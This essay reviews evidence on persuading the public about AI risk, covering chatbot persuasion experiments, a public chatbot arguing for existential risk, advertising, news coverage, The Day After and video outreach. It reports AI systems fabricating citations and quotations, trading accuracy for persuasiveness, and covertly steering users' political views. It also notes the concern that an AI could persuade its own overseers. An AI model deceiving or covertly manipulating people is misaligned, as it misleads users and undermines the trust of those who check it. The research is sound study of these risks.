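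A friend may also agree out of politeness, as the outsiders in ColonelMustard's informal tests may have done, so the end of the evening is a bad time to judge whether the argument persuaded them. The speaker will learn more by asking for the same three probabilities a month later, without repeating the argument first.

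## One-on-one conversations held by chatbots

Someone explaining AI risk to a friend can find the step the friend doubts and address it, but only for one friend at a time. A chatbot can also reply to each person's own objections, which an article with a million readers can't do, and it can reach many people because an extra conversation costs its owner very little. In principle, it could give everyone who would have received ColonelMustard's pamphlet the kind of 20-minute conversation that had persuaded ColonelMustard.

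Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people, mostly about conspiracy theories and politics. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of whether a chatbot changes beliefs about AI risk, so any case for using one has to rely on evidence from those other subjects.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence from a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that these theories meet emotional needs, which would make evidence nearly useless against them. The 2,190 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. The researchers gave all this to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model,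 and instructed it to talk the person out of the belief. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. Believers in both treatment groups lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers surveyed that experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and detected no fading of the effect.

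The effect could have come from the facts, from deference to a machine that seemed neutral, or from the experience of a patient conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
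| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had small effects. The researchers suggested that people might persuade just as well if they had comparable evidence available.

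Arguments alone had failed in the doorstep conversations about immigration. But those canvassers worked from a script, while the AI could answer the evidence each believer had given.

### How much the conversation adds

The single message in that experiment was tailored to its reader, which a leaflet can't be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with a fixed message as part of three experiments on 76,977 British adults. Participants said how far they agreed with a political statement, then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which argued for a side the researchers had chosen. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Some other participants only read a 200-word message written by one of the same models.

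Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The effect was roughly 10 points for conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversation remained.

The fixed message had about 70% of the conversation's effect, close to the 79% that Costello and his colleagues estimated for their tailored message. Other researchers have found even less benefit from conversation. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that interaction or tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots did about as well as fixed text, although his two experiments had only about 800 people each and may have been too small to detect a gap of three points.

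This is moderately encouraging for people who write pamphlets, but participants in these experiments had agreed to read the text. Part of Muehlhauser's complaint was also that readers of a short pamphlet would lack the background to follow it. Nobody knows whether 200 words about superintelligence would be 70% as effective as a conversation about it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different strategies. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to imitate deep canvassing did worse than that simple instruction. Giving them information about the person in advance, such as their initial opinion and reasons, added only about 0.4 points. Every model could still read and answer whatever people typed, so this last result doesn't mean that answering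 objections is useless.

### Against debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policy questions, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All conversations were typed, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

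| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it did not make them detectably more persuasive. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

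The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Someone explaining AI risk to a friend in person can talk much faster than a debater can type, and already has the friend's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that their results may not apply to speech or to people who know each other, so the table is weak evidence that a chatbot would persuade someone's friends better than that person could.

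The AI was also better at getting people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money over seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

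The conspiracy believers kept their new views for two months, while most of the effect on policy opinions had faded after one. This may be because a conspiracy theory rests on specific claims, and a believer who learns that one is false has no particular reason to accept it again, whereas later news keeps shifting policy opinions. If so, a chatbot might have a lasting effect on whether someone thinks AI training can produce unintended goals, and a shorter one on how worried they feel. This is speculative, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

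### Persuasive models and false claims

Persuading people with many facts is only attractive if the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When they asked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose some open models' replies. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations they could find, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

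The false claims were probably a by-product of prompting models to produce many facts, because a model seems to run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Developers have to keep a chatbot's claims accurate, because users can't be relied on to notice false ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of false claims people heard and their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones.

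It looks possible for a chatbot to persuade people using only accurate claims. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims in the 2024 conspiracy conversations as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot can also talk people into conspiracy theories, but is far less effective at this when told to give only accurate information. An honest campaigner would give the same instruction, and their chatbot would probably lose much less of its persuasiveness. The instruction would do less to ensure the accuracy of the central claims about AI risk, though, because a fact-checker can confirm that OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face but can't confirm a forecast about superintelligence.

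### When nobody has agreed to the conversation

The experiments so far put people into conversations with a set purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the subject has to come up on its own. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

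Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25).

The covert chatbot had few openings to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did discuss basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

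Timing also explains some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might be weeks old by the final survey. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about three times the average, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

Campaigners would gain little by covertly raising AI risk in everyday chatbot conversations. Users rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. If people found out, campaigners who warn that AI could manipulate the public would also find the tactic unusually hard to justify.

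### A public chatbot that argues for AI risk

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American nonprofit, runs a chatbot that openly tries to convince people that AI is an existential risk. MikhailSamin (2025) presented it to other people worried about AI in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone of an existential risk). MikhailSamin had explained the danger to strangers, from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament, and found that one could usually tell from their questions what information they were missing. The chatbot is an attempt to automate these conversations. Visitors enter their age, their profession and a question or reason for doubt, and the chatbot answers.

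After a reply, the chatbot asks the user how helpful the reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" (0) to "Completely changed my mind" (10). In October 2025, MikhailSamin reported 24 ratings with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The makers' fundraising page, AIGSI × AISGF, describes the average as users moving nearly halfway to completely changing their minds.

The ratings can't show how much the chatbot changes people's minds. The question is about helpfulness, but the top of the scale is about changing one's mind, so a visitor could give a 5 to a useful answer that didn't change theirs. Graham and Coppock's experiments suggest that people would report such changes inaccurately even if the question were clear. At least one of the zeros came from someone who already agreed, which makes the average too low as a measure of how the chatbot affects doubters. MikhailSamin was mostly worried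 about selection, because people who rate a reply may not be typical of those who use the chatbot. Visitors who found it annoying could have closed the page without rating it.

A commenter suggested asking paid survey participants the same question before and after they used the chatbot, and MikhailSamin agreed to look into it. A randomised test would be better. Researchers could send one group to the chatbot, another to a page making the same case, and a third to a chat about something else, then question all three groups again a few months later. If 40% of people would be concerned after reading the page, detecting a three-percentage-point advantage for the chatbot would take about 4,300 people in each group. Also questioning everyone beforehand could reduce this to about 1,500. Researchers in this field have already run much larger experiments.

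Several commenters on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* thought the chatbot was too keen to persuade and not curious enough about what people believed. One argued to it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded rather than six, which was still a terrible idea, and found that it kept trying to prove all six were loaded. The evidence on persuasion is more favorable to the chatbot's approach than these commenters were, since good listening did not make canvassers' stories more persuasive and facts did better than the deep canvassing style. But a chatbot that rejects a very high estimate of the danger because it isn't high enough is not teaching people how to think about the risk.

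### Whether visitors should believe it

In a comment on the announcement, the user titotal reported that the chatbot had attributed a survey figure of 69% and a quotation to a paper that contained neither. The links were also dead. titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". MikhailSamin replied that a notice on the page warns about invented links, that the chatbot had also told titotal that most surveyed researchers do not expect doom, and that people rarely ask it about surveys.

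This is a fair answer to the accusation of lying, but the notice isn't much use if people can't tell which claims are false. A visitor who checks and finds an invented quotation has good reason to distrust everything else the chatbot told them. A rival chatbot from the website AI Safety Info uses answers written by people and can link to its sources, so visitors at least have something to check. MikhailSamin thought it handled unusual questions less well, while someone who worked on it said it had improved a lot.

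Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether the method depended on being right, or whether someone could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines in the same way. MikhailSamin answered that it did depend on being right, because the chatbot makes valid arguments, but also admitted to keeping the instructions private in case somebody adapted them to argue for anything. The second part of the answer is more convincing, because Costello and colleagues found that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. So if the chatbot persuades many people, that will be very little evidence that AI is dangerous.

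Opponents can build chatbots too, and one commenter pointed out that they have billions of dollars to spend. The makers claim on their fundraising page that their side wins when both sides present their arguments. Researchers could test this by having a second chatbot argue that AI is no great danger and letting people talk to both. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project heard both sides at great length and barely changed their views, which is some reason to doubt the claim.

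Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make it little less persuasive. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew this from the start, and stating the AI's persuasive aim made no detectable difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Warnings may have more effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning before the conversation helped protect people from being persuaded. Campaigners should probably accept that loss of persuasion, since a belief that depends on the visitor not being warned is hardly worth producing.

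### People who would never start the chat

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) pointed out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change in people who have no choice about whether they see the message. A public chatbot, however, has to attract visitors. The AI Safety and Governance Fund says that about 5% of people click on its advertisements. Suppose 10,000 people see one and 500 click. If half of those have a proper conversation, and it changes the minds of a fifth of them, the advertisement has persuaded 50 people, or one in 200 of those who saw it. The half and the fifth are invented, and a fifth is generous, because it is about what the open conversation on basic income achieved when measured immediately afterwards.

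The visitors will also probably be more curious about the idea than people who scroll past. Even the paid participants in the experiments had chosen to take online surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that people who would refuse such conversations might respond differently.

Mass outreach could bring people to chatbots. Anyone who comes away from an article or film about AI risk with an objection could raise it with a chatbot straight afterwards, when they are most likely to want an answer. The chatbot could respond to that person's objection, which an article can't do. Nobody has measured how many people would use a chatbot this way.

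### An AI arguing that AI is dangerous

Asking an AI to explain why people shouldn't trust AI is a little odd. A visitor who accepts the conclusion might reasonably start to doubt the chatbot, and one who has just found it polite and helpful might not see why AI is a concern.

The first worry can mostly be answered. The argument is about systems far more capable than the chatbot, and a visitor can judge the chatbot's reasoning without trusting it. Distrust of AI also doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. Across three of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated that the conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was well below average. The conversations worked modestly better on people who trusted AI more, which is a drawback for a campaign that hopes to lower that trust.

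An AI might have an advantage over a person here. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a person. The chatbot argues that AI is dangerous because its makers instructed it to, and it would argue the opposite if somebody else instructed it to. The makers should say so on the page, even if this makes the chatbot less persuasive, because visitors might otherwise give the warning extra weight for coming from an AI.

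The second worry is harder to answer in the conversation, because a pleasant chatbot is some evidence, though weak, that today's systems are pleasant. The experiments above are stronger evidence for concern. In them, AI changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and people mostly didn't notice when it got the facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that an AI with bad goals could use the same ability on the people whose job is to check it.

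## Reaching large audiences through articles, talks, films and advertisements

Advertisements, newspaper articles and television films also reach people who never asked about AI, whereas a chatbot can only persuade people who open it. However, they may hold people's attention for only a few minutes. Most of the research on such messages comes from politics, and it suggests that changing opinions quickly is difficult.

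### Small effects on opinion

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign as the campaign released them. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. Their 59 experiments covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

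The average advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for voting intentions ran from about −0.7 to 2.1, so the true effect could be zero. Participants answered straight after watching, before they had time to forget.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign to support the popular explanation that advertisements have small average effects because they work very well on the right people and not at all on everyone else. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The effect on voting intentions typically varied by about two points from one experiment to another. An advertisement could therefore be several times more effective than average and still not transform a race.

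The researchers also pointed out that a few experiments could easily have misled them. If they had published only the statistically significant effects on opinions of the candidates, readers would have seen four results, some about ten times the true average. Theorists could have come up with explanations for why those four advertisements were special. A campaign that tests ten messages about AI on a few hundred people each and keeps the winner is likely to overestimate its effect in the same way.

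Advertisements don't seem to do much better outside surveys. In a randomised field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed advertisements more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

Voters are hard to persuade about presidential candidates because they already know so much about them. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that advertisements have larger, though still small, effects in less prominent races. This matches Kalla and Broockman's finding that canvassers do better when voters have heard less. It is also a reason to expect somewhat larger effects from advertisements about AI risk than from those about presidential candidates.

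Even a small effect can be worthwhile when the audience is large. An advertisement that raised the share of viewers who are concerned by one percentage point would persuade 100,000 people in an audience of ten million. But if 40% of people were already concerned, a study would need about 38,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that effect, so few organizers could tell whether their campaign had achieved it.

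### Large effects on conversation

News coverage can noticeably change what people talk about. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) ran 35 experiments with 33 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar in other news and randomly chose one for publication. They then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

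Posts rose by 19% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth. Over the week, about three extra articles led to about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 63% of an ordinary day's discussion. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. A single *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water coincided with a one-day rise of more than 300%, although the researchers could not randomise its publication.

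These results don't necessarily conflict with the advertising experiments, because articles can greatly increase public discussion by prompting a tiny minority to speak up. On the first day, about 3,300 more people than usual posted about the policy area, or roughly one American in 100,000. By contrast, raising average support for something by one percentage point means changing the minds of millions.

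The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view expressed in the articles. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if the articles prompted people who already held that view to post.

News can also teach people facts without changing what they want done. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a very large German news site. Visitors who joined the experiment saw what looked like its usual homepage. For some, the top story correctly reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw a false version in which it had risen. Afterwards, 68.5% of those who saw the true story knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. (The researchers then told everyone the truth.)

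The stories made almost no difference to how safe people felt walking alone after dark or to their support for facial recognition in public places. Three more experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, produced the same pattern. But people saw only one short item, and some policy questions had little to do with it. For example, someone could sensibly support facial recognition whether crime was rising or falling. So the experiments are better evidence that people learn facts from a headline than that facts never affect policy views.

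The researchers also ran the crime stories in advertising space, under the name of a news site they had invented. The effect on knowledge was still 23.7 points, about 70% as large as with a newspaper's backing. Apparently, a campaign can get a fact across without that backing, but someone could also use this method to spread a false claim.

If AI follows this pattern, an article about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would teach most readers that it happened, and some would talk about it. Fewer would conclude that AI could cause human extinction, and fewer still that governments should ban superintelligence. An article can supply evidence for those conclusions, but many readers will not draw them unless somebody spells out the steps.

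### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, with 62% of the households watching television at the time tuned in. No campaign about AI can count on an audience that large, so the film is a useful test of how much a very widely seen warning can do.

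Many people expected the television film *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* describes random national telephone surveys conducted before and after the evening broadcast. Researchers also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or weapons, and it did not start a new antinuclear movement. The one surprise was that support rallied to President Ronald Reagan.

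Surveys on a single evening could have missed earlier changes, since ABC's film was in the news before it aired, and later ones, since some viewers may have needed time to think. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used a household survey two weeks before the broadcast and another afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that press reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's effect. A film could well make people think more about nuclear war without changing their views on how many missiles the country needs.

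The film may have had its greatest effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After*, an article on the film's influence, that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The diary is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In the longer extract that Mental Floss quotes, Reagan wrote that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. A president who already favoured a strong deterrent could have written that without changing any policy.

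Even if Craig is right, Reagan saw the film privately, so its broadcast to 100 million viewers may have had little effect on him. A campaigner who wants to influence a president could conclude that the film was worth making, but not that the broadcast was what influenced Reagan.

### Articles and videos about AI

Direct tests of mass messages about AI risk are much smaller. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about threats to humanity, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch participants. Each of ten groups of 50 read or watched one item. Before and after, they listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

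The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos had a larger effect than articles. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise.

The lists measure belief poorly. People who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction will have AI on their minds and can easily guess which answer interests the researcher. The 40% figure also counts everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down, so people who simply reordered their list could make the items look more effective than they were.

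The rise of 6.8 points in the average estimate is better evidence, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average. It is about five times the rise AI Impacts found in 2024 after people read one short argument. A full article or video may be more persuasive than a short argument, but participants in the two projects also started from different estimates. Georgiadis had no control group, so some of the rise could have come from people being polite or thinking harder the second time they were asked. Georgiadis also did not measure how long the change lasted.

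Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a cheaper pilot with 100 Americans. Twenty were friends and family, and the other 80 came from a survey site for about $126 in total. Each person read one of four texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of why AI might take its goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about people gradually losing control. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

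Wilson took this as confirmation that short explanations readily change people's views. But participants were asked only afterwards whether the reading had affected their concern, and Graham and Coppock found that people answer this kind of question badly. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned". Friends and family had an obvious reason to be kind. No comparison group read something else, so nobody knows how many people would have claimed to be more concerned after reading about another topic.

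The story about losing control had the highest average score, but the differences among the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. People also spent more than twice as long on the story as on the summary of expert concern. The pilot therefore offers little help in choosing which argument to make.

### A talk to people who chose to come

The March 2026 event at Harvard had a better design than Wilson's pilot, because Kestin and Soares asked the same questions before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about six percentage points.

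What the event adds to the other studies is a comparison between newcomers and people who knew the arguments.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates did not fail to rise simply because they were already near 100%. The most natural explanation is that less of the talk was new to them. But the expert result depends on two people who lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that expertise makes people less worried.

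Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have rated their earlier familiarity low, and people who had learned nothing might have rated it high. That would produce some of the same pattern even if real familiarity made no difference.

Mass outreach most needs to reach newcomers, but only 16 of the 89 people had heard little or nothing about the topic beforehand. The organisers had advertised the event mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and a bookshop's mailing list. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The talk might have gone quite differently with an audience of randomly chosen undergraduates.

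A randomised test of a recording of the talk, with a follow-up survey, would answer most of these questions at modest cost. A campaign could learn about people who would never agree to watch a lecture by advertising in randomly chosen towns and polling residents there and in other towns.

### What attention costs

A message that persuades few of the people who see it may still be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. They estimated the total time people had spent watching each channel and multiplied it by scores for how influential the audience was, how well the videos got their message across, and how much they themselves agreed with the message. They then divided the result by the channel's costs, including the value of unpaid work, to get "quality-adjusted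 viewer-minutes" per dollar.

Good channels got about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar spent on promoting a YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight minutes of viewing. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar.

The scoring explains part of the gap. Abramovitch gave every channel at least double credit for its audience, and gave 12 times the credit to Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety, because almost everyone asked about such channels named him first. The basic advertising figures had no such multiplier. Mox, which was recruiting people for a fellowship in making AI safety videos, used a rounder figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That would still be far cheaper than advertising, but both figures are for channels that found an audience. Unsuccessful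 channels also cost money, and a donor can't tell in advance whether a new channel will find an audience.

Comparing the channels with each other is even harder. In a comment on the comparison, Michael Dickens ranked ten of them by views instead of minutes. The right-hand column below, calculated from Dickens's figures, shows viewing time per dollar as a multiple of the ten-channel average, before any adjustment for quality.

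| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewing time per dollar (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.1 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.7 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.2 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |

The TikTok clips rank first by views but last by viewing time. Dickens suspected that the first minute of viewing matters far more than the hundredth, which favours short clips. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone has ever acted on a video lasting less than a minute. Both could be right if clips make people aware of an idea but rarely lead them to act on it.

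The data were also unreliable. Trazzi said that the comparison had understated viewing time on TikTok about tenfold. Miles said that it had overstated the channel's funding and left out popular videos made for another channel, and so had underestimated its cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. That dispute was partly about whether to count unpaid time as a cost. Either correction would change the ranking, so the comparison is better evidence that successful videos are a cheap way to get attention than that a particular channel should be funded.

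Videos that reach many people do not necessarily persuade them to act. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post said that a video by the channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their political representatives, led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A video that the campaign group ControlAI made with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, led to far fewer emails. The commenter thought this was because Siliconversations had devoted its whole video to sending the email, instead of explaining AI risk and putting a link underneath. This explanation fits the finding that fear appeals work better when they ask for a single action. The two channels' viewers may also have differed in how worried they already were.

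The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory went further in the same discussion, calculating that the organisation's work in newspapers and magazines had converted about 1.8 million people. Across its studies, an average of 22% of people had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk, and at that rate 1.8 million converts would require about eight million readers. The calculation relied mostly on circulation figures, which the founder acknowledged might be too high. The real number of converts could easily be a small fraction of 1.8 million, because most people who buy a newspaper skip most of its articles, whereas survey participants had agreed to read the one they were given.

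### The book and the scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027* are two of the best-known recent attempts to explain AI catastrophe to the public. *AI 2027* is an online scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that describes how AI might overtake people within a few years. Neither the book nor the scenario has a public counter like a YouTube video's, and sales or page visits would not show how many people read to the end.

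The audience for videos based on *AI 2027* is easier to estimate. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent about $126,000 on one, including staff time. Dickens's figure of 36 views per dollar implies that it had been viewed about 4.5 million times by September 2025. Other channels made videos about the same scenario, but adding up their views would count many people more than once, because someone who watches one video about AI risk is likely to see others.

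If three cents a view is right, the video would have cost about $2.80 for each person persuaded if it changed the mind of one viewer in 100, and 28 cents if it changed one in ten. Nobody has measured what share of viewers it persuaded. The film about nuclear war suggests that the video's popularity is not enough reason to assume the lower cost.

### Whether a message for millions can stay honest

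Some people who take AI risk seriously object to mass outreach even if it persuades people. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that it could produce anything better than "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" that happened to imply AI was dangerous. Slowing AI down might provide useful time, but Shah guessed that such outreach would do more harm than good.

One worry is that a short message has to leave out most of the argument, and listeners will fill the gaps themselves. A person who hears that AI could kill everyone may picture a robot that hates people. If the first version to become popular contains a mistake, critics will attack the mistake, and anyone explaining the argument later will have to start by correcting it.

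Supporters of outreach reply that people don't need the technical argument to reach a reasonable view. They argue that companies say they are trying to build AI that surpasses people, that experts disagree about whether anyone could control it, and that slowing down unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than letting everyone die. These points fit in a short video and don't depend on a particular theory of how AI would behave. The Existential Risk Observatory's defenders add that people have a right to know about a danger to their lives, even if it distresses them.

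This is a good reply, but the simple version doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Some expert fears the worst about almost any new technology, so a listener still needs a reason to take these experts more seriously than the people who feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. The message can therefore be used honestly to argue for caution, but not to claim that catastrophe is probable.

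Wilson's texts leave some things out, which can be fair, but one also makes a doubtful claim. The text about losing control tells readers that its story is hypothetical, and the analogy about the eight-year-old omits how AI companies test their systems, which is fair in three minutes. But the summary of expert concern said that surveys generally find more concern among people who know more about AI, which the evidence in this area doesn't support. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average estimate of 16% for extinction or a similar disaster, lower than the 24% that ordinary Americans surveyed by AI Impacts initially gave on a similar question. The claim makes the text more persuasive, and readers have no way to notice that it is doubtful.

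Most viewers don't reach caveats at the end of a video. Abramovitch and Chen assumed, after talking to creators, that viewers typically watch about a third of a YouTube video. Trazzi reported that 15.5% of viewers finished one of the most popular TikTok clips. If a creator spends ten minutes on the danger and ends by saying that many experts disagree, most of the audience hears only about the danger. The uncertainty needs to come near the beginning, though that may make some viewers stop watching.

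The detail in *AI 2027* creates a different problem. Each added event makes the whole sequence less likely to happen exactly as described, yet a vivid sequence can be easier to believe than the general claim it illustrates. Viewers may also remember the year better than the argument. If 2027 passes without a takeover, some will decide the danger was never real, much as people do after a failed doomsday prediction.

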